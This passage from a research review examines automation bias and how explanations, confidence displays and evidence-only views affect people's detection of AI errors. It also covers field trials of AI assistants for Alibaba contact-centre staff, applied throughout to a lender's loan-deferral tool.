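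Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 participants answer six factual questions with a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could check its answers on the web, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on who checked. Eighty-two participants visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. A team's average checking rate may likewise hide that some people check everything and others check nothing.

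The researchers also varied the chatbot's manner. One version answered plainly, and a warmer one gave the same content with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with it, so someone who would otherwise agree half the time would agree about two thirds of the time. The estimated effect was nearly as large for right answers but narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree with whatever the chatbot tells them. The experiment did not show that warmth made participants' final answers less accurate. Warmth would add little to an agent-assist tool, because the employee needs the content and the customer never sees the tool.

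People's attitudes to the case they are deciding can matter as much as their attitudes to AI. Three of the papers in Romeo and Conti's review found no general tendency to follow the tool. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts, and a low score counted more heavily against teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than against those with Dutch ones. People followed advice that fitted what they already believed. A lender's employee who thinks most callers exaggerate their troubles may likewise accept a wrong recommendation to refuse a request, and would perhaps be quick to override a wrong recommendation to grant one. Romeo and Conti argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, since radiologists in another experiment relied on AI advice even though they rated its quality lower than that of human advice.

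### Expertise

Experience reduces automation bias but leaves much of it in place. Romeo and Conti report an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms. Wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern among doctors reading heart traces. Wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from about 86% to 27% among others.

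Trained people appear to do better in other comparisons. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. Cadets abandoned their first answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public, but the two groups differ in many ways besides training. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker signs of automation bias when domain experts did tasks like those in their own jobs than when crowd workers judged matters they had no stake in. It attributes the difference largely to motivation. The radiologists' results show that expertise and a familiar task do not always prevent automation bias.

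Knowledge of the particular task may matter more than years in the job. In the reviewed experiment closest to the loan case, by Dikmen and Burns, 40 university students assessed loan applications. Students who received specialist knowledge about lending along with the AI's predictions relied less on the wrong predictions. Long experience, however, can make people rely less on advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the pathology experiment, more experienced professionals moved less towards the AI's estimates, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this could also lead them to neglect accurate advice.

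### Better tools and less checking

A tool's accuracy affects how hard people check it. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either accept the tool's recommendation without effort or make an effort to find the right answer. If a right decision is worth 1 and the effort subtracts 0.1, checking is worthwhile only when the tool has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The recruiter would check a recommendation with a 15% chance of error but accept one with a 5% chance.

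When a tool is more accurate, people find fewer of its recommendations doubtful enough to check, and they miss the mistakes in those they don't check. In the model, the combined accuracy of person and tool can therefore fall as the tool improves, then rise again as the tool approaches perfection. This result depends on the assumption that anyone who checks a recommendation finds the right answer.

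Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 applications for a software job, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so each applicant's real test result was known. Each recruiter worked either without a tool or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and practised with feedback before judging the 32 applications that counted.

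Recruiters with the 85% tool spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% tool, and followed its recommendations more automatically. They were also less accurate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the 85% tool, 75.4% with the 75% tool and 72.3% with no tool. The difference between the two tools was clearer only on a measure that also included recruiters' confidence. Collins also notes that the instructions described the 85% tool more favourably, which may have caused some of the effect.

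The finding about effort is more useful to a lender because it suggests that staff will check less after an upgrade. They would then catch a smaller share of mistakes just when the remaining ones have become harder to find. This is still not a reason to buy a worse tool, since the recruiters would have done best by accepting everything the better one recommended.

### Rejecting right advice

Recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the 85% tool. They were actually right 74.4% of the time, so in every 100 applications they overturned about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. This evidence supports Collins's argument that they interfered too much. More experienced recruiters improved on the weaker tool's advice, but the same independence made them less accurate when the tool was perfect.

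In an even more extreme case, from the emissions experiment, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion. Recognising that it was correct required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Lack of knowledge, which had made workers miss wrong suggestions elsewhere, made them reject a right one here. A new employee who does not know that the lender has a separate deferral rule for mortgages could make either mistake.

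People also misjudge when a tool is likely to fail. In the chatbot experiment, participants disagreed more with answers to questions they thought were hard for a chatbot. This helped when the answer was wrong, but perceived difficulty was also the strongest predictor of rejecting right answers. Believing that a case is too complicated for the tool is therefore a weak reason to override a recommendation unless the employee knows which kinds of case the tool handles badly.

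*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is often cited in discussions of under-reliance. Fifty doctors diagnosed cases with or without access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their reasoning, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. Some doctors may have rejected good advice, but others may never have asked the question that would have produced it. Only rejecting good advice is under-reliance, and an agent-assist tool that shows its recommendation automatically removes the need to ask.

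### Why the rates do not combine into one figure

The experiments give rates from 3.9% to well over half, and averaging them would be meaningless because they count different things. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which 20 are wrong. Alone, the reviewer would have decided 15 of those 20 correctly and made the same mistake as the tool in the other five. With the tool, the reviewer gives way in six of the 15 and so accepts 11 wrong recommendations in all. The same behaviour then yields four different rates:

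| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned, out of all recommendations | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of wrong recommendations | 6 / 20 | 30% |
| Right answers abandoned, out of those the reviewer would have got right alone when the tool was wrong | 6 / 15 | 40% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of all wrong ones | 11 / 20 | 55% |

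The pathology figure of 7% is of the first kind, so it does not mean that professionals caught 93% of the AI's mistakes. It would shrink if the AI made fewer mistakes, even if people behaved as before. The 31% for broken rules in the emissions experiment is a detection rate. It corresponds to accepting 69% of those wrong suggestions, so it belongs with the last kind. The doctors' 76.1% is a different kind of measure because it averages over cases with and without planted errors.

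Most of these figures also leave out omission errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a tool for clinicians that withholds low-confidence predictions. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians miss something that is there. A lender's tool that withholds low-confidence predictions about hardship could likewise lead staff to miss customers who are in hardship.

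### How far the results carry over to service staff

None of the experiments described here tested customer-service staff. Crowd workers see a task once, and many try to finish quickly. Doctors have years of specialist training and often judge images that are hard to verify. Unlike either group, a loan servicer has a written policy to consult and handles the same few kinds of request every day. Loan servicers might therefore catch a larger share of wrong recommendations than the people in the experiments did, or a smaller share if the routine dulls their attention.

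Wrong advice was also far more common than in a tool that a company would keep using. It made up four of the seven scored suggestions in the emissions task, half of the chatbot's answers, and half of the recommendations for the doctors who received planted errors. An employee who sees 40 recommendations a day from a tool that errs 2% of the time would see a wrong one less than once a day on average. The recruiters' drop in effort suggests that people would put less effort into checking such a tool, so they would probably catch a smaller share of its errors than participants did in the laboratory. The sessions were too short to show how far checking declines over months.

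The reviewers in these experiments also had no customer waiting. A caller adds pressure but can also supply the fact that proves the tool wrong. The workers checking emissions had the evidence on the screen, and the pathologists had the image in front of them. Their results measure how well people find mistakes in information they share with the tool. We can infer little from them about whether an employee who hears that a borrower lost her job nine days ago will act on it.

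## Experiments on whether explanations help reviewers

An explanation can help an employee notice a bad recommendation by showing the bad reason behind it. An employee who reads "refuse: stable employment" while the caller describes losing her job has more reason to doubt the recommendation than one who reads only "refuse". But the same note could also persuade the employee by making the refusal look well considered. If explanations expose mistakes, people who see them should accept fewer wrong recommendations and at least as many right ones, whereas if explanations persuade, people should accept more of both.

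In many early experiments, people who saw explanations made better decisions. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in these experiments was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people follow it more often, including blind trust, would have improved their results. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

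Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw highlighted words or a short written argument. On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

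For the admission test, the researchers took the arguments for right answers from a preparation book and wrote arguments for wrong answers in the same style. These arguments still made participants less accurate when the AI was wrong, so poor machine writing doesn't explain this result. For the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and the researchers suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less.

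### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) offered a different reason for the failures, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Reading an argument about a passage takes roughly as much effort as answering the question about it, so someone unwilling to do the task is also unwilling to check the explanation, and accepts the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation helps when it reduces the time and effort needed to check a recommendation against the facts.

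Suppose an employee is willing to spend three minutes checking a refusal. If working out the case from scratch takes eight minutes, the employee will accept the refusal unless an explanation brings the check under three minutes. If it takes only two, the employee would check anyway, so an explanation would change little. On this account, explanations should help most when a task is hard but its answer is easy to check.

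Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but following a drawn path is quick. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants to choose the true exit from four, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest (50 by 50 squares) it reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved accuracy.

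The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by writing the path out as directions such as "left, up, right". Participants accepted about as many wrong exits with these directions as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the researchers turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The bonus in the emissions experiment may have failed because any one worker had little chance of earning it.

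Mazes are an unusually favorable test of the argument, because every wrong explanation visibly showed the mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) agrees that explanations are useful only as far as they let people verify the answer, but argues that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

Some parts of a lender's decisions are easy to verify, and others are hard. If the tool links its refusal to a policy clause, an employee can open the clause and compare it with what the caller has said. The clause allows a deferral after a loss of income, and the caller has just lost her job, so the employee can spot the mistake in perhaps half a minute. If the clause comes from the car-loan rules, the employee may be able to tell from its heading.

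A list of factor weights such as "missed payments +0.235, near-limit balance +0.185" is quick to read but leaves most of the checking to the employee. The employee can easily confirm both facts on the account, but would have to assess the borrower's risk from scratch to judge whether they justify a refusal. A factor list should therefore help employees catch wrong inputs, such as a missed payment that the borrower can prove she made, more than it helps them catch bad reasoning from correct inputs.

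### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

Researchers at the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, tested explanations against both kinds of error. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults each to judge five decisions an algorithm had made on credit-card applications. Participants imagined that they were the applicant, treated the applicant's profile as true, and accepted or challenged each decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for each correct answer.

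The decisions came from a simple model that predicted whether an applicant would miss a payment in the next 12 months. One acceptance and one rejection were correct, and the other three rejections were wrong:

- **Wrong input.** The algorithm's data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant's profile showed did not exist.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm rejected an applicant because of debt-collection accounts alone, ignoring an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using only 11% of the available credit.
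- **Relevant factor ignored.** The algorithm did not consider an applicant's income of £280,000.

Participants could confirm the wrong input by comparing two entries. The other two rejections contained errors in the decision logic, which no comparison could confirm, so participants had to judge for themselves whether such an applicant was likely to miss a payment.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. A data list showed all six pieces of information available to the algorithm, each with its source and the average for past applicants, and included a warning that the algorithm did not always use everything. A factor list showed only the information the algorithm had used, with how important each item was and whether it had helped or hurt the application. A combined version added averages and sources to the factor list. The fullest version also stated the decision rule. According to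 the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule for the correct acceptance was to accept anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt-collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the last 24 months, meaning none of either.

The table shows the detection rate for each wrong rejection.

| Explanation | Wrong input | Too much weight on one factor | Relevant factor ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
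| Data list | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Factor list | 94% | 71% | 40% |
| Factor list with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the decision rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

The factor list made participants slightly better at detecting the wrong input but considerably worse at detecting the errors in logic. Adding the rule reduced detection of all three errors. The fuller explanations did not make participants noticeably better at recognising correct decisions, but there was little room for improvement because every group accepted at least 93% of them.

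Belton and colleagues suggest two reasons. A shorter list leaves fewer entries to compare, which makes a wrong one easier to spot. But an explanation of the algorithm's logic may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule is good. Participants who see that an applicant was rejected for having a debt-collection account, as the rule requires, may look no further. The layout probably also contributed. The data list put the £280,000 income next to an average of about £43,000 for past applicants, while the factor list left income out because the algorithm had not used it. Participants could still see the income in the profile, but nothing in the explanation drew attention to it. The experiment did not test these reasons separately.

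About 85% of participants who saw the factors could name the algorithm's most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw the data list. More of them also felt confident about challenging a wrong decision (76% to 78%, compared with 72%), but they challenged fewer wrong decisions. A lender that chose between explanations by asking staff whether they were clear and gave them confidence could therefore pick the one that led staff to miss more mistakes.

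The participants judged as consumers, whose position differs from that of service staff. An applicant knows whether a debt-collection account is genuine, and the instructions removed any doubt about the profile. An employee has to decide whether to believe the caller, and may need to ask for proof. Staff also know the lender's policy, which could help them question a rule or make them more inclined to enforce it. Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results cannot show that any explanation is better than none. The 92% to 95% in the first column is encouraging for the unrecorded job loss, because a note reading "employment: stable" allows the same kind of comparison between the record and what the person knows.

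### Showing evidence without a verdict

If an argument for a recommendation makes people accept it, a tool could show the evidence and leave out the recommendation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with raters who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, written out its reasoning and reached a verdict. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of this output, and a tenth saw none of it.

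The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right on about 60% of them, while raters without help were right on 69.3%. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right on 73.3%, the only significant improvement in any group. When the fact-checker's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no detectable harm.

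Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did better when the fact-checker was right, with 86% accuracy, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, so raters could draw their own conclusions. In the loan case, an evidence-only display would show the deferral clause and an employment entry last updated in March, but not the word "refuse".

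In a later round, evidence no longer significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and raters who saw the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence were less accurate than those without help. The raters came from the same pool but had more practice by then, and accuracy without help across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7%. Service staff who handle deferrals every day probably resemble the practised raters more than the new ones, at least until the policy changes.

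An evidence-only display also loses much of the time that a recommendation is supposed to save. Across the ten groups, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, or about one every four minutes. Staff could spend that long on a disputed refusal, but not on every question in a call.

### Written reasoning among tutors and nurse schedulers

Experiments in which people judge matters from their own work give less support to written reasoning. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online panel to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. The AI verdicts came from GPT-4 and were right in 16 of every 20 cases. Participants worked without AI, with the verdict alone, with written reasoning, with highlighted words, and with both reasoning and highlighting.

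Seeing the AI's reasoning made people accept more of its verdicts, both correct and incorrect, as the persuasion account predicts. The figures below come from the published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance.

| | Detection rate | False-override rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors, verdict alone | 34% | 21% | 1.7 |
| Tutors, with reasoning | 25% | 16% | 1.6 |
| Online panel, verdict alone | 25% | 13% | 1.8 |
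| Online panel, with reasoning | 20% | 12% | 1.8 |

The ratio hardly changed, so the reasoning did little to help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. With an AI that is 80% accurate, review is better than accepting every verdict only if the ratio exceeds 4. The reasoning made people readier to accept verdicts, and because most of those verdicts were right, accuracy rose slightly, from 70% to 73% among tutors. The overall effect of explanations on accuracy was not significant, and with a less accurate AI, the same readiness to accept verdicts could have lowered accuracy.

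Highlighting did not significantly change either rate. Participants spent 6 to 7 seconds on each item with the verdict alone and 10 to 13 seconds with an explanation of either kind. The tutors also overrode more correct verdicts than the online panel did, so their expertise made them more sceptical but not more accurate overall.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, used eye-tracking glasses to see where people looked when they had an explanation. Twelve ward managers and four nurses at a hospital each considered six suggested changes to a shift plan, once with short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing" and once without. Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful, and several said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. But participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with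 reasons and 4.44 without.

The reasons did change where participants looked. Participants spent 24% of their viewing time on the advice and its reasons, compared with 19% when they saw the advice alone, and the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. The researchers conclude that participants used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking for themselves. That is plausible, but the experiment did not record which suggestions were right. Participants may have accepted more of the right suggestions and fewer of the wrong ones, or they may have needed less time with the plan. With only 16 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate change in acceptance. Service staff could likewise read the reasons and spend less time on the customer's account.

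### Two possible answers, or a share of the task

A tool can also show its two most likely answers to encourage people to compare them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with GPT-5-mini on hard questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. On 122 questions where the model's confidence was low, showing its top two answers with brief explanations raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone.

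Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions the model answered correctly, where people improved by 17.4 percentage points. Where its main answer was wrong, they improved by 5.3 points, which could be chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, such as by pointing to one possibility in a long text. On tedious questions, people used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

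The researchers also had the model break each question into smaller ones and send people the parts it was least sure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required web searches. It lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions and made no difference on deception. Each figure comes from about 30 questions at most, so the exact sizes mean little.

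The failure on deception is more informative. The model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but did not include a check for whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A lender's tool could similarly prompt an employee to confirm the loan type, payment history and employment entry, but not to check whether anything had changed since the last update.

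### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can accept the advice. They might have to give their own decision first, or wait for the explanation to appear. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people reject more correct advice, and that participants did best with the ones they liked and trusted least. *To Trust or to Think* reports that the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy demanding thinking. A contact centre that introduced cognitive forcing should therefore expect complaints from staff and cannot assume that it would help everyone equally.

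Forming a view first would also take time, because it means doing most of the task. If that takes two minutes per recommendation, 1,000 recommendations would take a lender's staff more than 33 hours. Doing it only for 100 refusals, where missed mistakes do more harm, would take a little over three hours.

A log of first decisions would show which employees had switched to a wrong refusal and which had agreed with it from the start. Asking for a decision before showing the recommendation also suits the job-loss case, because an employee who has to decide alone has more reason to ask why the borrower wants the deferral. Bansal and colleagues raise a milder version, in which the AI gives an explanation only when it disagrees with the person's first answer. That would save reading time but would not catch mistakes that the person and the tool share.

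### Flagging uncertainty

A confidence figure is quicker to read than a full explanation, and in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, showing the figure alone worked about as well as showing both. Some participants chose a cut-off, often between 80% and 100%, and trusted the AI when its confidence was higher. Reviewers who follow such a rule save time on the easy cases but miss every mistake the AI makes with high confidence.

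The researchers also gave people an argument for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

Showing confidence scores did not help the fact-checking raters. When the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with a confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters, while those who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. Confidence scores can also fail to identify doubtful cases. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance on questions about deception.

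A more detailed display of uncertainty can be worse still. The nurse schedulers saw forecasts of staffing needs with a shaded band around the line, which was wider when the forecast was less certain. Many looked for the band's highest point instead of its width, even with a note explaining how to read it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, they scored 0.94 or more when asked which days needed action, and between 0.28 and 0.50 when asked which days were most or least certain. Adding the band lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 out of 7. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Rollwagen and colleagues recommend coloured risk levels or warnings in words, but their experiment tested neither. On a call, a warning such as "employment not confirmed since March, ask the customer" would at least show staff what to do about the uncertainty.

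### How far verification cost explains the differences

In most of the experiments, showing the tool's own reasoning alongside its verdict did not reliably help people catch mistakes. Highlighting reduced over-reliance in large mazes but made no significant difference among tutors. The effort needed to check the AI's answer can explain this difference. A highlighted path lets a person check the whole answer, whereas highlighted words only show what the AI treated as relevant, so the person still has to judge whether the answer is right.

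The account also fits the raters who stopped benefiting from evidence. As they got better at checking facts, doing the task alone became easier, so the quotations saved them less effort. New service staff may benefit from a linked clause that their experienced colleagues know by heart.

Effort alone does not explain why some explanations did harm. If only effort mattered, people would ignore an explanation that was too hard to check, and their decisions would stay the same. That happened with the written maze directions, which contained no argument. Tutors who saw written reasoning spent several extra seconds on each item and then accepted more wrong verdicts, which suggests that they read the reasoning and found it convincing. Persuasion therefore seems to be a separate effect, and an explanation can make checking easier while also making people less inclined to check.

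In the Financial Conduct Authority's experiment, participants who saw the decision rule missed more mistakes, even though they could easily verify that the algorithm had followed it. The account should therefore define checking as comparing the recommendation with the facts and the lender's policy, and explanations need to make that comparison easier. Making the explanation itself easier to confirm can direct people's effort to the wrong question.

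Only the maze experiments deliberately varied the effort needed to check a recommendation. In the other studies, checking effort is an interpretation made after the results were known, and a defender could always say that an unsuccessful explanation had not made checking easy enough. A fairer test would first time how long staff need to verify a recommendation with each display, then plant errors and see whether staff catch the largest share of them with the displays that allow the quickest checks. For a job loss that nobody has recorded, the quickest check is to ask the caller, and an explanation makes that easier only if it includes the question to ask.

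## Field studies in contact centres

Four field studies have followed contact-centre staff as they served real customers. Two took place at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, one at an American software company and one at a company with subscription customers. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the tools made service faster and better, so they measured time, customer satisfaction and, in some cases, whether the problem was solved. They did not directly measure how well staff judged the tools' suggestions, so this has to be inferred from their other data.

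### Alibaba's assistant for chat staff

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao from 23 January to 19 February 2024. It involved 5,940 workers with less than a year in the job, most of them with four or five months. They handled refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and similar after-sale problems, and usually had two or three chats open at once.

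Alibaba gave 2,895 of these workers, chosen at random, an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The assistant showed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution in a separate box that customers could not see. For instance, it might indicate that the customer was asking about an exchange and suggest offering to speed it up. Workers could send the text with one click, copy and edit it, or ignore it.

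Workers with the assistant used its suggestions in 21.5% of their chats. They sent the text unedited in 17.1% of chats and edited it first in 4.4%. Unedited use rose steadily over the four weeks, while edited use stayed about level. Of these workers, 17.9% never used a suggestion, and 6.2% used one in every chat.

Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the customer's problem by 7.9% and total chat length by 1.1%, and raised ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These averages include the many chats in which workers ignored the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that using it in every chat instead of none would cut identification time by 27.6% and chat length by 4.1%, and raise ratings by 0.18 points.

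The assistant had no detectable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant gave workers no new remedies to offer, because Alibaba's rules on what they could do stayed the same. The result also suggests that wrong suggestions did not cause many extra repeat contacts. But repeat contacts reveal only some mistakes. For example, a borrower who is wrongly told that she cannot defer a payment may believe it and never call again.

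When workers used the assistant, customers uploaded fewer pictures, wrote shorter messages and more often gave brief replies such as "yes" or "okay". Perhaps the assistant had identified the problem correctly and left them less to explain. But its diagnosis may also have kept customers from mentioning facts that would have contradicted it. A borrower who reads "You would like to know why we refused your deferral?" can truthfully answer yes without mentioning that she has lost her job. The trial cannot show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because the customer is often the only source of facts that the tool lacks.

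### Did workers avoid the wrong suggestions?

None of the four studies directly recorded whether each suggestion was right, but Ni and colleagues estimated this roughly. At the end of each chat, Alibaba's workers must choose a category for the customer's problem, such as refund or repair. The researchers used keywords to infer a category from the assistant's text and compared it with the worker's choice. Workers used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched the category they later chose and 19.1% of those that did not.

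If every mismatch was a mistake and every unused suggestion an override, the workers' detection rate would be 80.9% and their false-override rate 77.2%. The ratio of the two rates is about 1.05, so workers were barely more likely to pass over a mismatched suggestion than a matching one. The published figures imply that roughly two thirds of the suggestions matched. Even for a tool that is right only two thirds of the time, the ratio must be above 2 for review to improve on accepting every suggestion.

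Those suppositions are too simple. Workers who left a suggestion unused may have typed the same diagnosis in their own words, which is not an override. The categories are also only a rough measure of whether a suggestion was right. About 77% of chats concerned refunds, so a suggestion could match the category and still propose the wrong remedy. A worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also have recorded the wrong category, so the mistake would count as a match. Conversely, the researchers counted vague text such as "How may I help you?" as a mismatch unless it was the customer's first contact, although such text is not wrong.

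Workers with the best earlier customer ratings used matching suggestions 4.2 percentage points more often than mismatched ones, and those with the worst ratings 3.4 points more often. Customer ratings are therefore a weak guide to who is good at spotting a poor suggestion. Workers took about six to eight seconds on average to decide what to do with a suggestion, which is enough time to compare a diagnosis with the customer's last message but hardly enough to read through an order history.

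Five months after the trial, 834 workers answered an anonymous survey about the assistant. Two thirds said they tended to follow it when they were busy. About half said they did so in complex cases that required looking through a customer's history, compared with only 28% in simple cases. If these answers are accurate, workers relied on the assistant most when checking it was hardest. In the trial's logs, however, workers used the assistant slightly less at busier times, when they had more chats open.

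### The decline among the best-rated workers

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the bottom fifth but lowered them by 0.28 points in the top fifth. Customers of the top fifth also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem.

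There is little evidence that the best workers had started to follow bad advice. They used the assistant in 18.3% of their chats, compared with 39.3% in the bottom fifth, and the suggestions they received matched the final category about as often. Ni and colleagues propose that the assistant disrupted how these workers handled several chats at once. When workers in the top fifth used it, they spent about 27% more time away in other chats and replied 9% more slowly. Most of the increase in repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which suggests that customers felt the conversation had ended before they were finished. The researchers consider this consistent with their explanation but not proof of it.

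Some of the decline may be unrelated to the assistant. Workers who reach the top fifth on four weeks of ratings have usually had some luck, so their ratings will tend to fall afterwards with or without a new tool. Comparing them with top-fifth workers who had no assistant would remove this effect, known as regression to the mean. However, the adjustments listed for the published regressions cover each worker and each day, not how each fifth changed over time.

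The estimates are also close to the raw changes among workers with the assistant. Ratings rose by 0.80 points in the bottom fifth, where the estimated effect is a rise of 0.81, and fell by 0.16 points in the top fifth, where the estimated effect is a fall of 0.28. If the estimates still include regression to the mean, they overstate both the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top.

### Supervising an AI that speaks to customers

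Later in 2024, Alibaba tested a system in which the AI answered customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from 15 to 31 August. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 workers to supervise the AI while still handling most chats themselves. The AI handled only standard problems, which made up less than a tenth of all chats.

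Workers could watch the AI's chats on a screen and take over at any time. Two algorithms also monitored the chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond the AI's abilities, and handed a chat to the worker when they detected either. A takeover resembles an override, but it happens after the customer has read the AI's messages, whereas an employee can reject a drafted reply before anyone else sees it.

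Because Alibaba assigned workers at random, the trial gives good evidence on the effect of the system as a whole. Chats that the AI was allowed to handle became about 15% shorter, and their ratings fell by 0.41 points. Repeat contacts within seven days did not clearly change. In chats that workers still handled from start to finish, ratings rose by 0.09 points, and workers switched away to other customers less often.

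Alibaba could not assign the reasons for a takeover at random, so to compare them, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats that the AI had started with a similar chat that a control-group worker had handled alone. They matched on the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance. The table shows how the AI's chats differed from their matches. The changes in length are converted from the logarithms in the regressions, so they differ somewhat from the percentages in the paper's text.

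| Reason for takeover | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request beyond the AI's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

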